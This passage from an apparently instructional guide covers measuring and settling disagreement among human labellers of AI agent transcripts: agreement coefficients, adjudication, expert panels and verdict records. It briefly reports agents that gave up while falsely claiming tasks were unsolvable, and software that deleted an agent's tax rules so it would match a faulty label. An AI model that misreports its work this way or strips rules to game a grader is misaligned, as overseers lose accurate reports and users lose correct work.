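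Even the larger numbers may be too low, because a rater usually labels many items and brings the same habits to each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared simulations that ignored this with others that accounted for it. On one measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for the chatbot-safety conversations and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments.

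These numbers come mostly from questions of opinion, where the spread of answers is part of what the evaluator wants to know, so they don't mean that 20 lawyers should read every hour-long transcript. If the question is whether the agent charged the right card, extra labellers serve only to catch mistakes. Buying more items instead of more labels per item won't correct those mistakes. If a labeller is wrong on 15% of items, labelling ten times as many will make the estimate more precise, but about 15% of the labels will still be wrong.

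### When one label is enough

Experts are scarce and their time is expensive. Kim and colleagues paid theirs $70 an hour. At that rate, if each transcript takes half an hour to read, labels for 200 transcripts would cost $7,000 from one expert and $70,000 from ten. In a narrow specialty, a team might not find ten suitable people at any price. Even with its large network of physicians, OpenAI obtained only two verdicts for most HealthBench cases. Ten per case would have required about 295,000, nearly five times as many as it collected.

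Dubois and colleagues accept one careful labeller for objective features, such as whether a tool call succeeded, and suggest adding others only to catch lapses of attention. For subjective features, such as harmfulness or tone, they want several. Whether a feature is objective isn't always obvious in advance. In their example, a single researcher labelled whether agents had refused a task, because the guide treats refusal as relatively objective. While reviewing the results, the researcher noticed that some agents had given up while claiming that the task was unsolvable, and widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include these cases. A second labeller might have exposed the gap earlier by putting those runs in a different category.

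One expert's label can reasonably serve as the reference if she can point to the answer in the evidence packet and rarely changes her verdict when she sees the item again. A second expert who labels a sample independently should also rarely disagree with her, and no serious decision should depend on a single verdict. The question of whether an agent stated the price before charging a card will often meet these conditions, but the question of whether it took advantage of a grieving customer almost certainly won't.

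The second expert's sample can be small, but its size limits what the team can conclude. If the two experts agree on all 20 items drawn at random, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If they agree on all 50, the rate is probably below 6%. Five disagreements in 50 would suggest that about one label in ten depends on who gave it.

Sending the second expert only the contentious items would be cheaper still, if anyone could identify them beforehand. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases would split the physicians. Using features such as the length of the response and the wording of the criterion, their model ranked a split case above a unanimous one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that used the text's meaning did no better than guessing. Borgohain and Mariathas cite earlier research that reached 78%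 for scans of diabetic eye disease, so prediction may be easier for standardised images than for open-ended answers. The first expert can instead mark the items she is unsure about, but these won't include her confident mistakes, so the second expert also needs a random sample of the rest.

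## Measuring disagreement and settling it

When two people label the same transcripts separately, some of their verdicts will conflict. The team needs to know how much they disagree, and why, before it chooses which label to keep.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which both labellers gave the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it makes the labels look more reliable than they are, because some verdicts would match by chance. Two labellers who each passed 90% of transcripts at random would match on 82% of them (81% where both pass and 1% where both fail).

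Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each labeller kept their own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below it.

Suppose labellers A and B judge two batches of 100 transcripts. They disagree equally often in both.

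| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 70 | 40 |
| Both fail | 5 | 35 |
| A passes, B fails | 15 | 15 |
| A fails, B passes | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 75% | 75% |
| Agreement by chance | 71% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.14 | 0.50 |

In the first batch, A passes 85 transcripts and B passes 80. By chance they would both pass 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, and both fail 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%, so they would agree on 71%. They actually agree on 75%, which is only 4 points higher out of a possible 29, so kappa is about 0.14. In the second batch, A passes 55 and B passes 50, so they would agree on 50% by chance. Their actual agreement is 25 points higher out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.5.

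The lower kappa reflects a real weakness in the first batch. Of the 30 transcripts that at least one labeller failed, both labellers failed only five. In the second batch, they both failed 35 of 60 such transcripts. A team that wants to find policy violations should worry about the first result, which does not show up in the raw agreement of 75%.

The labellers may have been just as careful with the first batch. Suppose two labellers are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 75% of any batch, but their kappa will be about 0.49 if half the transcripts deserve a pass and about 0.15 if 95% do. In the second case, each labeller correctly fails about four of the five bad transcripts in every hundred, but also wrongly fails about 14 good ones. Most of their "fail" labels are mistakes, even though they are still right 85% of the time overall.

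Neither kappa shows that the labels are right. If every transcript has one correct verdict, exactly one of the two labels is wrong on each of the 25 disputed transcripts in each batch, so the labellers' average accuracy is at most 87.5%. It could be far lower, because both may be wrong about any of the 75 transcripts they agree on, and no calculation from the table can detect those errors.

### Other coefficients, and how to read them

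If one labeller passes every item, kappa is 0 however often the other agrees, because raw agreement and chance agreement both equal the other labeller's pass rate. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to study AI harms, got a kappa of 0.000 on some samples for this reason, although the labellers agreed on most items.

Researchers with lopsided labels therefore often report Gwet's AC1 as well. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* sets out its formula, which has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With two possible verdicts, chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the two labellers' average pass rate, and it can't exceed 50%. For the first batch it is 29%, so AC1 is 0.65. For the second, AC1 is 0.50, the same as kappa. AC1 ranks the first batch above the second, while kappa ranks it far below. AC1 is more stable when nearly everything passes,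 but it can make a pair of labellers look dependable when they seldom agree on a failure. Whichever coefficient it uses, a team looking for rare violations should also report how often both labellers failed the same transcript.

Krippendorff's alpha suits projects that don't fit kappa's design of two people who both label everything. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends it for its flexibility: it allows any number of labellers, missing labels and several kinds of scale. The formula is

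α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. For yes-or-no verdicts, every mismatch counts the same. On a five-point severity scale, the evaluator can make a 4 against a 5 count for less than a 1 against a 5. Alpha would be a natural choice if six labellers each read a different third of the transcripts. For the two batches above it comes to 0.14 and 0.50, so it doesn't remove kappa's sensitivity to lopsided labels.

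Many papers translate these numbers into words with a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the words also don't carry over to AC1. If they did, the first batch would rise from "slight" to "substantial" agreement just because the formula changed. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, found recommended minimums for kappa ranging from 0.4 to 0.8 and advised against using any of them as a pass mark. They prefer to treat a low value as a reason to find out where labellers disagree.

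A small sample makes the agreement coefficient uncertain. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), three people judged whether newspaper articles were about uncertainty over economic policy, and each pair had 40 articles in common. One pair agreed on 75% of them, with a kappa of 0.47 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.73, which ranges from "slight" to "substantial" agreement. The other pairs had kappas of 0.83 and 0.90, so the pooled kappa of 0.74 doesn't show how low the first pair's was.

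The Polish labellers also rated their confidence. Excluding the articles on which either was unsure raised agreement only from 87.5% to 89.7%. By those percentages, both labellers were fairly confident in 11 of the 15 disagreements, so asking them to flag doubtful items would have missed most of them.

### Finding the cause

Suppose labeller A fails an airline's agent for pressing a passenger to take a voucher instead of a refund, and labeller B passes it. B may have overlooked the agent's third mention of the voucher. The packet may have left out an earlier chat in which the passenger had already declined. The rubric may forbid "repeated offers" without defining "repeated". The labellers may also agree on what happened and what the rubric means, but differ on how much persistence is fair towards a tired passenger stranded at midnight.

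These causes look the same in an agreement table, so the labellers have to discuss their reasons. It helps if each labeller first points to the messages that decided their verdict.

| Cause | What comparing notes reveals | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One labeller missed or misread something and withdraws the verdict | Correct the label, and look at workload if slips are common |
| Missing evidence | The answer depends on something the packet left out | Complete the packet, then have both label the item again |
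| Ambiguous rubric | They agree on what happened but read a rule differently | Clarify the rule in a new version and relabel the items it affects |
| Difference of judgement or values | They agree on the facts and on the rule's meaning, but weigh them differently | Keep both verdicts, or have whoever is responsible for the standard choose |

Two labellers can't tell whether they disagree about values until they have seen the same evidence and read the rule the same way. The wrong remedy can also raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. For example, if two labellers disagree because a tool result is missing, training them together may teach them to make the same guess, which would raise kappa.

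Some disagreements are only about when something happened. Thomas and colleagues describe classroom video labels where raw agreement often exceeded 90% but kappa was low, because labellers placed the same activity at slightly different times. Two people labelling a transcript turn by turn can disagree in the same way if one marks the pressure at the turn where the agent repeats its offer and the other marks it at the turn where the passenger gives in. A rule about which turn to mark would remove the conflict.

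Differences of judgement are easiest to see in work that experts do differently. In another of Thomas and colleagues' examples, a tutor gives a student a hint. One experienced teacher calls it good support and another says it gives away the answer. Both views are defensible, and more training wouldn't make one of them right.

### Counting votes and weighting them

Majority vote is the simplest way to settle a conflict, but it is less reliable when labellers share mistakes, as the earlier figures showed. It also gives every labeller equal weight regardless of accuracy and treats a narrow result as settled. If five labellers split 3–2, three of the ten possible groups of three would have reached the opposite verdict.

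In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) argue that narrow votes make rankings of AI agents fragile, because removing one labeller can flip an item's label and so change an agent's score. Their proof requires only one item with a one-vote margin. They acknowledge in their proof sketch that a flipped item will reorder two agents only if the agents' scores were already close.

Weighting the votes can help if some labellers are better than others. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each person's accuracy without an answer key. A typical version for pass-or-fail labels works like this:

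1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. For each labeller, estimate how often they say "pass" when the answer is "pass" and how often when it is "fail".
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each item deserves a pass.
4. Estimate the rates again from the new probabilities, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that A and B are each right 70% of the time and C 95%, and that passes and fails are equally common. A and B pass a transcript and C fails it. If the transcript deserves a pass, the chance of getting these three labels is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.0245. If it deserves a fail, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.0855. The probability of "fail" is therefore 0.0855 / 0.11, or about 78%, although the vote was 2–1 for "pass".

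The method estimates each labeller's accuracy only from how the labels agree with one another. If A and B share a misunderstanding and C doesn't, the method may rate C as the least accurate and give her labels less weight. It also assumes that each person is equally accurate on easy and hard items, which is unlikely for a cardiologist who sometimes has to judge tool errors. Finally, it needs more than two labellers. With only A and B, there are four possible pairs of verdicts on an item. The counts of those pairs supply three independent numbers, but the method has to estimate five: the overall pass rate and two rates for each labeller. It therefore can't establish whether A or B is more accurate.

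Bonagiri and colleagues use the same kind of model but don't reduce the result to a single label. For the transcript above, an agent would get a credit of 0.22, the probability that the transcript deserves a pass. The agent's score is the average of its credits. They report that this gives more stable rankings than majority vote, both on simulated data and on several sets of human labels. They also prove that, if the model describes the labellers correctly, the scores stop depending on which labellers took part as the number of items grows. This makes the scores more reliable but not necessarily more valid.

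### Discussion and a third opinion

Labellers can also meet and talk through each conflict, as Im and a colleague did. Discussion can reveal why they disagreed, which a vote cannot. It relies on people changing their verdicts because of the evidence or the rubric, not because they are tired, outargued or junior.

Discussing conflicting labels can raise agreement considerably. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes a study by Nahum and colleagues in which two experts checked the factual consistency of texts where a group of language models disagreed with the original labels. The experts worked separately, without seeing the original labels or the models' labels, and then discussed every conflict. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for any number of labellers, rose from 0.486 before the discussion to 0.851 after it.

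Only the first of these figures measures how well the experts agreed independently, since the second shows how many conflicts they resolved by talking. In the same study, the language models GPT-4 and PaLM2 scored 0.706 and 0.750, apparently for consistency across different prompts. Both models look more consistent than the experts before discussion but less consistent than the experts after it.

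Thomas and colleagues object to papers that say only that labellers discussed their disagreements until kappa reached 0.80. Readers can't tell whether the labellers found mistakes or pressured a minority into giving up a reasonable view.

Deference to a senior colleague is a particular risk because it is hard to tell from persuasion. Suppose a manager and a new employee discuss 40 transcripts they labeled differently and settle on the manager's original verdict for 36. The manager may know the rubric better, or the employee may have learned not to argue. The team can check by asking an outsider to label the 40 transcripts without seeing either verdict. If the outsider agrees with the employee on about half of them, the manager's expertise is a poor explanation for the 36. Deference would be less likely if both people wrote down their reasons before the meeting and the junior one spoke first.

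A third labeller can instead decide only the items on which the first two disagree, which costs less than hiring three people to label everything. If each labeller is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, this gives the right label about 94% of the time, the same as a majority vote of three. It takes about 2.3 labels per item rather than three, because the first two agree on roughly 75% of items.

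But the adjudicator never sees an item that the first two both got wrong. In the first batch above, the final pass rate could be anywhere from 70% to 95%, depending on how she settles the 25 conflicts. If she reads one rule strictly, her reading becomes the standard for all the hard cases under that rule.

The person settling a disagreement can judge the item blind or after reading both labellers' reasons. A blind verdict is more independent. Reading the reasons may help her notice a tool result she would otherwise have missed, but it can also sway her. The most careful approach is to record a blind verdict first and then read the reasons.

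### What medicine does with expert panels

Doctors often have to test a new diagnostic method for a disease that no single test can confirm. One solution is to give a group of experts everything known about each patient and use their joint diagnosis as the reference standard. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that did this, on conditions including dementia and heart failure.

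The panels were small. Of the 63 studies that reported panel size, 29 used two experts and 18 used three, and the largest panel had nine. In some studies the members first judged each patient alone, while in others they went straight to a joint discussion. Nearly all the panels worked from paper summaries, and only nine studies also showed them original results such as X-ray images. Panel members who work from a summary depend on the person who wrote it, much as labellers depend on whoever builds their evidence packets.

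Only 29 of the 81 studies reported how they handled disagreement. Their methods included calling in another expert, taking a majority vote and seeking more information. In a study of 206 heart patients, a four-person panel counted the disease as absent whenever its members couldn't agree. That rule is quick and consistent, but it turns doubt about a patient into a negative diagnosis. An AI team would be treating doubt the same way if it passed every agent whose transcript the labellers disagreed on.

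The review found neither theoretical evidence nor practical guidance on which panel method is best. Its reviewers settled disagreements about what the studies contained by discussion, and called in a third person for one paper. They didn't formally measure how well they agreed. *The LEADING guideline* has since set reporting standards for diagnoses by expert panels.

Some panels also work without the result of the test under study, just as labellers should work without an LLM judge's verdict. A panel that sees the result could use it in the diagnosis, which would make the test seem more accurate than it is. Researchers call this incorporation bias. At least 23 of the reviewed studies withheld the result. Two had the panel diagnose each patient twice, first without the result and then with it, which shows how much the result influenced the experts.

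A study of Eustachian tube dysfunction, a common ear problem, shows how to check whether a panel's conclusions are repeatable. The researchers divided six experts from different countries into two panels of three. Each panel diagnosed about half the patients, but both diagnosed 20 of the same patients, so the researchers could compare the panels' final diagnoses. Agreement between individual experts wouldn't have shown whether the panels' conclusions were repeatable, because a discussion can reach different conclusions depending on who takes part. The researchers withheld the results of the tests under study from the panels, except for one test that ear specialists already use routinely.

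### When more than one verdict is correct

Some conflicts remain after the labellers have corrected their slips, completed the packet and agreed on the wording. An item is indeterminate if the rubric as written allows more than one correct verdict. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* names two sources of indeterminacy: too little context to know what a speaker meant, and a concept, such as "stereotype", that is too loosely defined to settle the case.

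Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that an item often has no single true label and that disagreement carries information about the item. Plank made the related argument in 2022 that variation in human labels should be studied. A developer can learn from knowing that half of passengers find a reply rude and half find it refreshingly direct. If the reference standard keeps only the majority's label, an LLM judge that agrees with 49% of people is marked wrong.

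The argument for keeping disagreement is weaker if the labels still include mistakes. If four labellers read the tool result and one missed it, their disagreement doesn't reflect two perspectives. A team should therefore check for errors before deciding to preserve a disagreement.

Often, though, someone has to act on a single answer. An airline must decide whether to refund a passenger, and a company must decide whether to release an agent. When labellers persistently disagree over a company's own policy, the policy's owner still has something to decide. For an agent that handles payments, she might count any transcript with a defensible "fail" as a failure. She can make this choice about which risk to accept after the labelling, and the labellers' own verdicts remain available if she changes her mind.

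### Judging the judge when several ratings are acceptable

Even a record of every labeller's verdict loses information if each labeller had to choose one answer. Suppose 60% of labellers mark a comment "not toxic" and 40% mark it "toxic". They may all be certain, or some of the 60% may think "toxic" is equally reasonable and have picked "not toxic" only because the form required one answer. If 30% of those who chose "not toxic" would also accept "toxic", then 58% of all labellers accept "toxic" (40% plus 30% of 60%). A website that removes comments when at least half of people accept "toxic" would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the recorded labels are identical.

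In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study how this loss affects tests of LLM judges. They compare forced choice, where a labeller picks one answer, with response sets, where the labeller picks every answer that could reasonably apply. They prove that, under their model of how people choose, nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices unless the instructions tell labellers what to do when several answers fit.

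They then used 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, each with at least three human ratings per item. They gave language models both kinds of instruction and sampled each model ten times per item. The models differed greatly in how they handled doubtful cases. In the task of judging whether summaries were fluent, the estimated chance that a model would also accept the positive answer after choosing the negative one ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

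Guerdan and colleagues next tested the usual way of choosing a judge, which is to pick the one that agrees best with people's forced choices. They measured how well the chosen judge filtered content, based on how often it and people would make the same decision, and how well it estimated how common a property was. In the published version, they report that across 11 tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen this way performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

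In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the forced choices for toxicity, but its filtering decisions matched people's 30% less well than Mistral Small's. Mistral Small was the best judge of the eight, but the usual test would have led a team to reject it because it ranked seventh in agreement with the forced choices.

These are worst cases, and for some tasks the usual test picked the right judge. The existing datasets also contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would have accepted a second answer. They tried a range of values taken from the models, but people may fall outside it. The experiments are good evidence that forced choice can badly mislead a team, but they don't establish how often it does.

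They first recommend adding a "maybe" answer to the form and telling labellers to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. This has to be separate from "can't tell from this packet", since a labeller may have all the evidence and still find both verdicts defensible. Where a "maybe" answer isn't possible, they suggest collecting response sets, though these may take labellers more effort.

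A team that already has thousands of forced choices can keep them, ask labellers to give both a forced choice and a response set for a small sample, and use the relationship between the two to adjust the rest. In the experiments, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as response sets for every item. Those human response sets were simulated, so a team should start with 100 and check whether the choice of judge changes as it adds more.

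## Recording the verdict with its evidence, rubric version and reasons

Once labellers have settled their disagreements, many teams keep little more than the verdict for each item. This may become a problem when somebody doubts a label. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to search queries, and checked the answers against official labels from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine tests. In a pilot with 70 pages, the workers' answers agreed with one another and with those of a researcher who had judged the pages blind, but not with the official labels. The researchers studied the official labels closely but could not explain the mismatch, because they had only the verdicts and a description of each topic. They abandoned that data and used another set.

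A verdict record would have given them somewhere to look. It keeps the verdict together with its evidence, rubric version, reasons, author and history.

### One "fail" and its record

Suppose an airline's spreadsheet contains the row "run 0417, consent to charge: fail". The row concerns an agent that charged a passenger for a seat upgrade. Someone who finds it a year later could explain it in several ways:

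- **A slip.** The passenger agreed plainly, and the labeller overlooked her message.
- **An outdated rule.** She answered "fine, whatever", which version 1.0 of the rubric didn't count as agreement but version 2.0 does.
- **A sound judgement.** She agreed to $80 and the agent charged $95.

The airline should correct the label if it was a mistake, relabel the run if the rule has changed, and fix the agent if the judgement was sound. The spreadsheet row doesn't show which of these applies, but a record of the verdict's evidence, rubric version and reasons would.

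| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item identifier | Airline run 0417 |
| Content hash | 3f9a…c21e (shortened) |
| Evidence packet | Full transcript up to the charge, uncut tool results, payment policy of 1 June 2026, run settings |
| Question asked | Did the passenger agree to the charge before the agent made it? |
| Verdict | No (fail) |
| Confidence | High |
| Rubric version | 2.0, frozen on 3 August 2026 |
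| Passages relied on | Messages 22 and 23, tool call 24 |
| Rationale | "The agent quoted $80 and she accepted. It then charged $95, which she never agreed to." |
| Labellers | L1, payments compliance officer; L2, customer service supervisor; both human, both trained on version 2.0 |
| Date of labels | 12 August 2026 |
| Blinded to | The agent's model, the LLM judge's verdict, each other's labels |
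| Original labels | L1: no. L2: yes |
| Adjudication | 14 August 2026: L2 had missed the amount in tool call 24 and withdrew the "yes" |
| Later changes | None |

A content hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. If anyone changes a single character of the file, the program will almost certainly produce a different string, so a reader can check that they have the same transcript the labellers judged. The identifier alone can't guarantee this. In McDonnell and colleagues' main study, the official labels dated from 2009 and belonged to web pages identified by address. Many of the stored copies had lost their images or layout, so the workers read the live pages, which might have changed. One researcher judged 200 live pages blind and matched 95% of the official yes-or-no labels. This suggested that the changes had probably done little harm, but finding that out took 200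 extra judgements. A hash would have revealed immediately which pages had changed, but it couldn't have restored the old ones, so someone also has to keep the file.

The packet should also include the run's settings. Dubois and colleagues recommend understanding a model's token limit, tools, instructions and surrounding software before interpreting its logs. (Tokens are the fragments of text a language model reads and writes.) A transcript that stops because the agent reached its token limit can look as if the agent gave up.

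Recording the exact question each reviewer answered prevents apparent disagreements from being mistaken for real ones. In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam imagines a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because it is accurate, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. If the file holds only "pass" and "fail", the reviewers appear to contradict each other even though they answered different questions.

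The labeller's identity matters because people can judge the same items differently. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another. Kappa between pairs was only 0.31 to 0.41, and the four people used the answers in different proportions. If a labeller later turns out to have misread a rule, a team that recorded who gave each label can find the affected labels. The record needs a stable code for each person, with their role and relevant training, but not necessarily their name.

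### What nobody can decide once a part is missing

Suppose the airline keeps everything in the record except the evidence. A reader can see L1's claim that the agent charged $95 but can't check it. They also can't tell whether L2 overlooked the amount or never saw it because the software had cut it from the packet. L2 may need a reminder to read tool results if they overlooked it, but the airline may need to rebuild hundreds of packets if the software cut it.

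If only the rubric version is missing, the reader can confirm that the agent quoted $80 and charged $95, but can't tell whether the rubric had a rule about amounts at the time or L1 applied her own. An earlier version might have allowed small price differences, which would make L2's "yes" correct under that version. The airline then can't decide whether this "fail" belongs in the same failure rate as last month's fails.

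A missing rationale is easier to overlook, because the remaining fields still seem to explain the verdict. The passenger said "fine, whatever" and the agent charged the wrong amount, so a labeller could have failed the run for either reason. Under version 2.0 only the amount should count, but a labeller who still had version 1.0 in mind might have objected to the casual reply. She would have reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, and would probably fail the next run in which a passenger says "fine, whatever" and pays the agreed price. Without the rationale, the airline also won't know which old failures depended on its rule on amounts when it next changes that rule.

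Comparing the parts of a record can also expose errors. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes contract reviews in which each record held a reviewer's decision on whether a clause broke the rules, the text the reviewer had flagged, and a written reason. A program that turned the reviews into reference labels searched each record's metadata for a particular piece of text. If that text was missing, the program recorded "no violation", even if the reviewer's comment described one. It labelled one agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses as compliant. When an AI agent spotted the omission, the judge marked the agent wrong. Software for automatically improving the agent's instructions then deleted the tax rules so that the agent would match the label.

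Anyone who compared the false labels with the reviewers' comments could see that they contradicted each other. If the team had kept only the labels, its data would not have shown that the reviewers had decided otherwise.

Many teams keep the evidence, the rubric and the comments in separate places. The transcripts sit in a log archive that deletes old files, the rubric is a shared document that people overwrite, and the comments stay in the labelling tool until the subscription ends. Each arrangement is reasonable by itself, but the spreadsheet of verdicts lasts longer than any of them. A record can link to these materials instead of copying them into one file, but every link should lead to a fixed version that the team has agreed to keep for as long as it uses the verdict.

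### Whether asking for reasons improves the labels

In their main study, McDonnell and colleagues tested the effect of requiring labellers to support their verdicts. Workers judged 700 web pages in two versions of the task. They gave only a verdict in the first version, and in the second they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. Five workers judged each page in each version.

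| Measure | Verdict only | Verdict with excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss's kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated these figures, so the gain came from asking for them. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a fuller report on the same experiment, gives two possible explanations. People may think harder when they have to support an answer, or they may be less tempted to click at random when someone could check their work. The researchers had only the submitted answers, so they couldn't separate these effects. The difference matters to a team that employs experts, because a cardiologist who already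 labels carefully has little to gain from a deterrent against random clicking.

Careless workers may also have avoided the version that required more work. Kutlu and colleagues found that experience didn't explain the gain, since accuracy rose from 63% to 78.5% among experienced workers and from 61.5% to 74.7% among the others. Their check covered only 43% of the original judgements because they had since lost the rest, and it doesn't rule out that the careful workers in each group were the ones who stayed.

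The small difference in time applies to workers who had completed at least 20 tasks. They were 8% of the workforce but did about half the work. In an earlier study by Zaidan and colleagues, three trusted labellers took twice as long to judge a film review when they also marked the most important words and phrases behind their verdict. For an hour-long agent transcript, the added time could fall anywhere between these two results. Finding the decisive message may take most of the effort, and a labeller who has already found it only has to note its number.

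Excerpts also make a verdict easier to check. In a third version of the task, McDonnell and colleagues showed one worker's verdict and excerpt to later reviewers, who could confirm or change the verdict. One worker and one reviewer reached 85% accuracy, and one worker and four reviewers reached 96%, compared with 92% for five workers who each chose their own excerpt. The reviewers also agreed more often (kappa 0.85), but they had all seen the same first answer, so this doesn't measure independent agreement.

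In two of the reviews, the text recorded with the label revealed a problem. A worker marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to someone looking for a dog to adopt, but copied out a passage about rescue dogs that needed homes and the fees for adopting them. The reviewer saw that the passage supported the opposite answer and corrected the verdict. On another page, a reviewer lowered "Definitely Relevant" to "Probably Relevant" because the rescue organisation was in Australia and the searcher was probably American. The searcher wanted the locations of rescue organisations, but the description of the search didn't say which country the searcher was in. Without the reviewer's comment, the two labels would not have revealed this gap.

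Claims that something is absent are harder to support. A labeller can quote one sentence about dog adoption to show that a page is relevant, but can't show that a page has nothing useful by quoting part of it. For irrelevant pages, some workers copied an error message or placeholder text, and others typed "N/A". Many failures in agent transcripts are omissions, such as never verifying the passenger's identity. For these, the labeller can record where they looked: "Read all nine tool calls before the booking lookup. None verifies her identity."

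These results come from one labelling task, and a follow-up didn't reproduce all of them. In the original data, accuracy rose from 92% to 96% when the researchers discarded verdicts whose excerpts overlapped little with other workers' excerpts. *Crowd vs. expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) tried the same filters on other data, and accuracy fell. Discarding unusual reasons is risky in any case, because the labeller who gave them may be the only one who found the decisive passage. Wahi describes a judge that made a similar mistake. An agent and a human reviewer both rejected a contract clause but explained the problem differently, and the judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase.

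### Reasons that people find afterwards

A labeller may decide first and find a reason later without being aware of it. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most swaps went unnoticed, and some people justified their choice by describing features of the face they had rejected. A labeller with a rubric and a transcript has more to go on than someone choosing a face by taste, but a fluent and sincere explanation is still weak evidence of what led to a decision.

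Labels can also stay the same while the reasons for them change. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) asked the same five people to judge whether a statement followed from a text, and then from a picture. The researchers picked 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed between text and picture, which gave 850 pairs of explanations to compare. The person kept the same label in 391 pairs, but gave a different reason in 157 of those (about 40%).

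The new reasons may be genuine, since a picture contains details that the text leaves out, or some people may have formed an impression first and then found support for it in whatever they were shown. The study doesn't show which happened, and the share would probably be different in an ordinary sample. But it does show that two identical labels can rest on different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found a related pattern between people. Those who gave the same type of reason usually chose the same label, but the reasons varied more than the labels.

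When a language model gives its verdict before its reasons, the reasons can't have influenced the verdict, because the model writes one word at a time. Wahi's judge for code quality originally gave its score before its explanation. When Wahi reversed the order without changing the rubric, the judge's exact matches with the reference scores rose from 23 of 54 code directories to 28. The judge had matched 25 before Wahi tried to improve it, so the net gain was three directories. Giving half the labellers a form that asks for the passages before the verdict would be an easy way to test whether the order matters for people too.

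A rationale that makes a claim about the evidence is useful even if it doesn't accurately describe the labeller's thinking. Whatever L1 was thinking, a colleague can check "The agent quoted $80 and charged $95" against the transcript and decide whether it justifies a "fail" under version 2.0. "The agent seemed pushy" gives the colleague much less to check. Teams should therefore judge a rationale as an argument for the verdict.

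A sound argument doesn't show that the labeller considered everything, or that they would have changed their verdict if the argument had failed. A team that needs to know can change the fact the argument relies on and ask the labeller again. If L1 still answers "no" for a copy of run 0417 in which the agent charges $80, her verdict didn't depend on the amount.

### Whether a person or a model made the label

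The record needs to show who or what produced each label, because one benchmark can mix human and model scores. Wahi's code-quality benchmark contains 54 software directories, each scored on a five-point scale. Senior engineers scored 15 of them and settled their disagreements by consensus. The team then adjusted a language model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to score the other 39.

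Wahi discloses this and says it would be wrong to call these "expert human labels" when most of them aren't. But later in the paper he refers to "54 expert-labeled repositories" and describes the matches across all 54 as agreement with human experts. If an author writing about this problem can lose track of the distinction within a few pages, someone who downloads the scores without the paper has little chance of recovering it. Marking each label "human" or "model" in a separate field would preserve the distinction.

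The missing distinction also makes one of Wahi's results hard to interpret. The team tuned the judge on a subset of 15 directories, apparently the ones that the engineers had scored, and reached 80% exact agreement. The same instructions gave 51.9% on all 54. Those percentages correspond to 12 of the 15 and 28 of the 54, so the judge matched the labels on 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Wahi concludes that the tuning overfitted the judge to the small subset. That may be right, but the labels for the other 39 also came from a model instead of the engineers. The judge could have disagreed with that model in cases where the engineers would have agreed with the judge. To find out, engineers would have to score some of the 39.

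The labelling model has the same weakness. The team adjusted it to match the engineers on 15 directories, so the average gap of 0.3 points is weak evidence of its accuracy on the rest. Wahi's agents and judges also all came from one model family. If the labelling model did too, a judge could match its labels by making the same mistakes.

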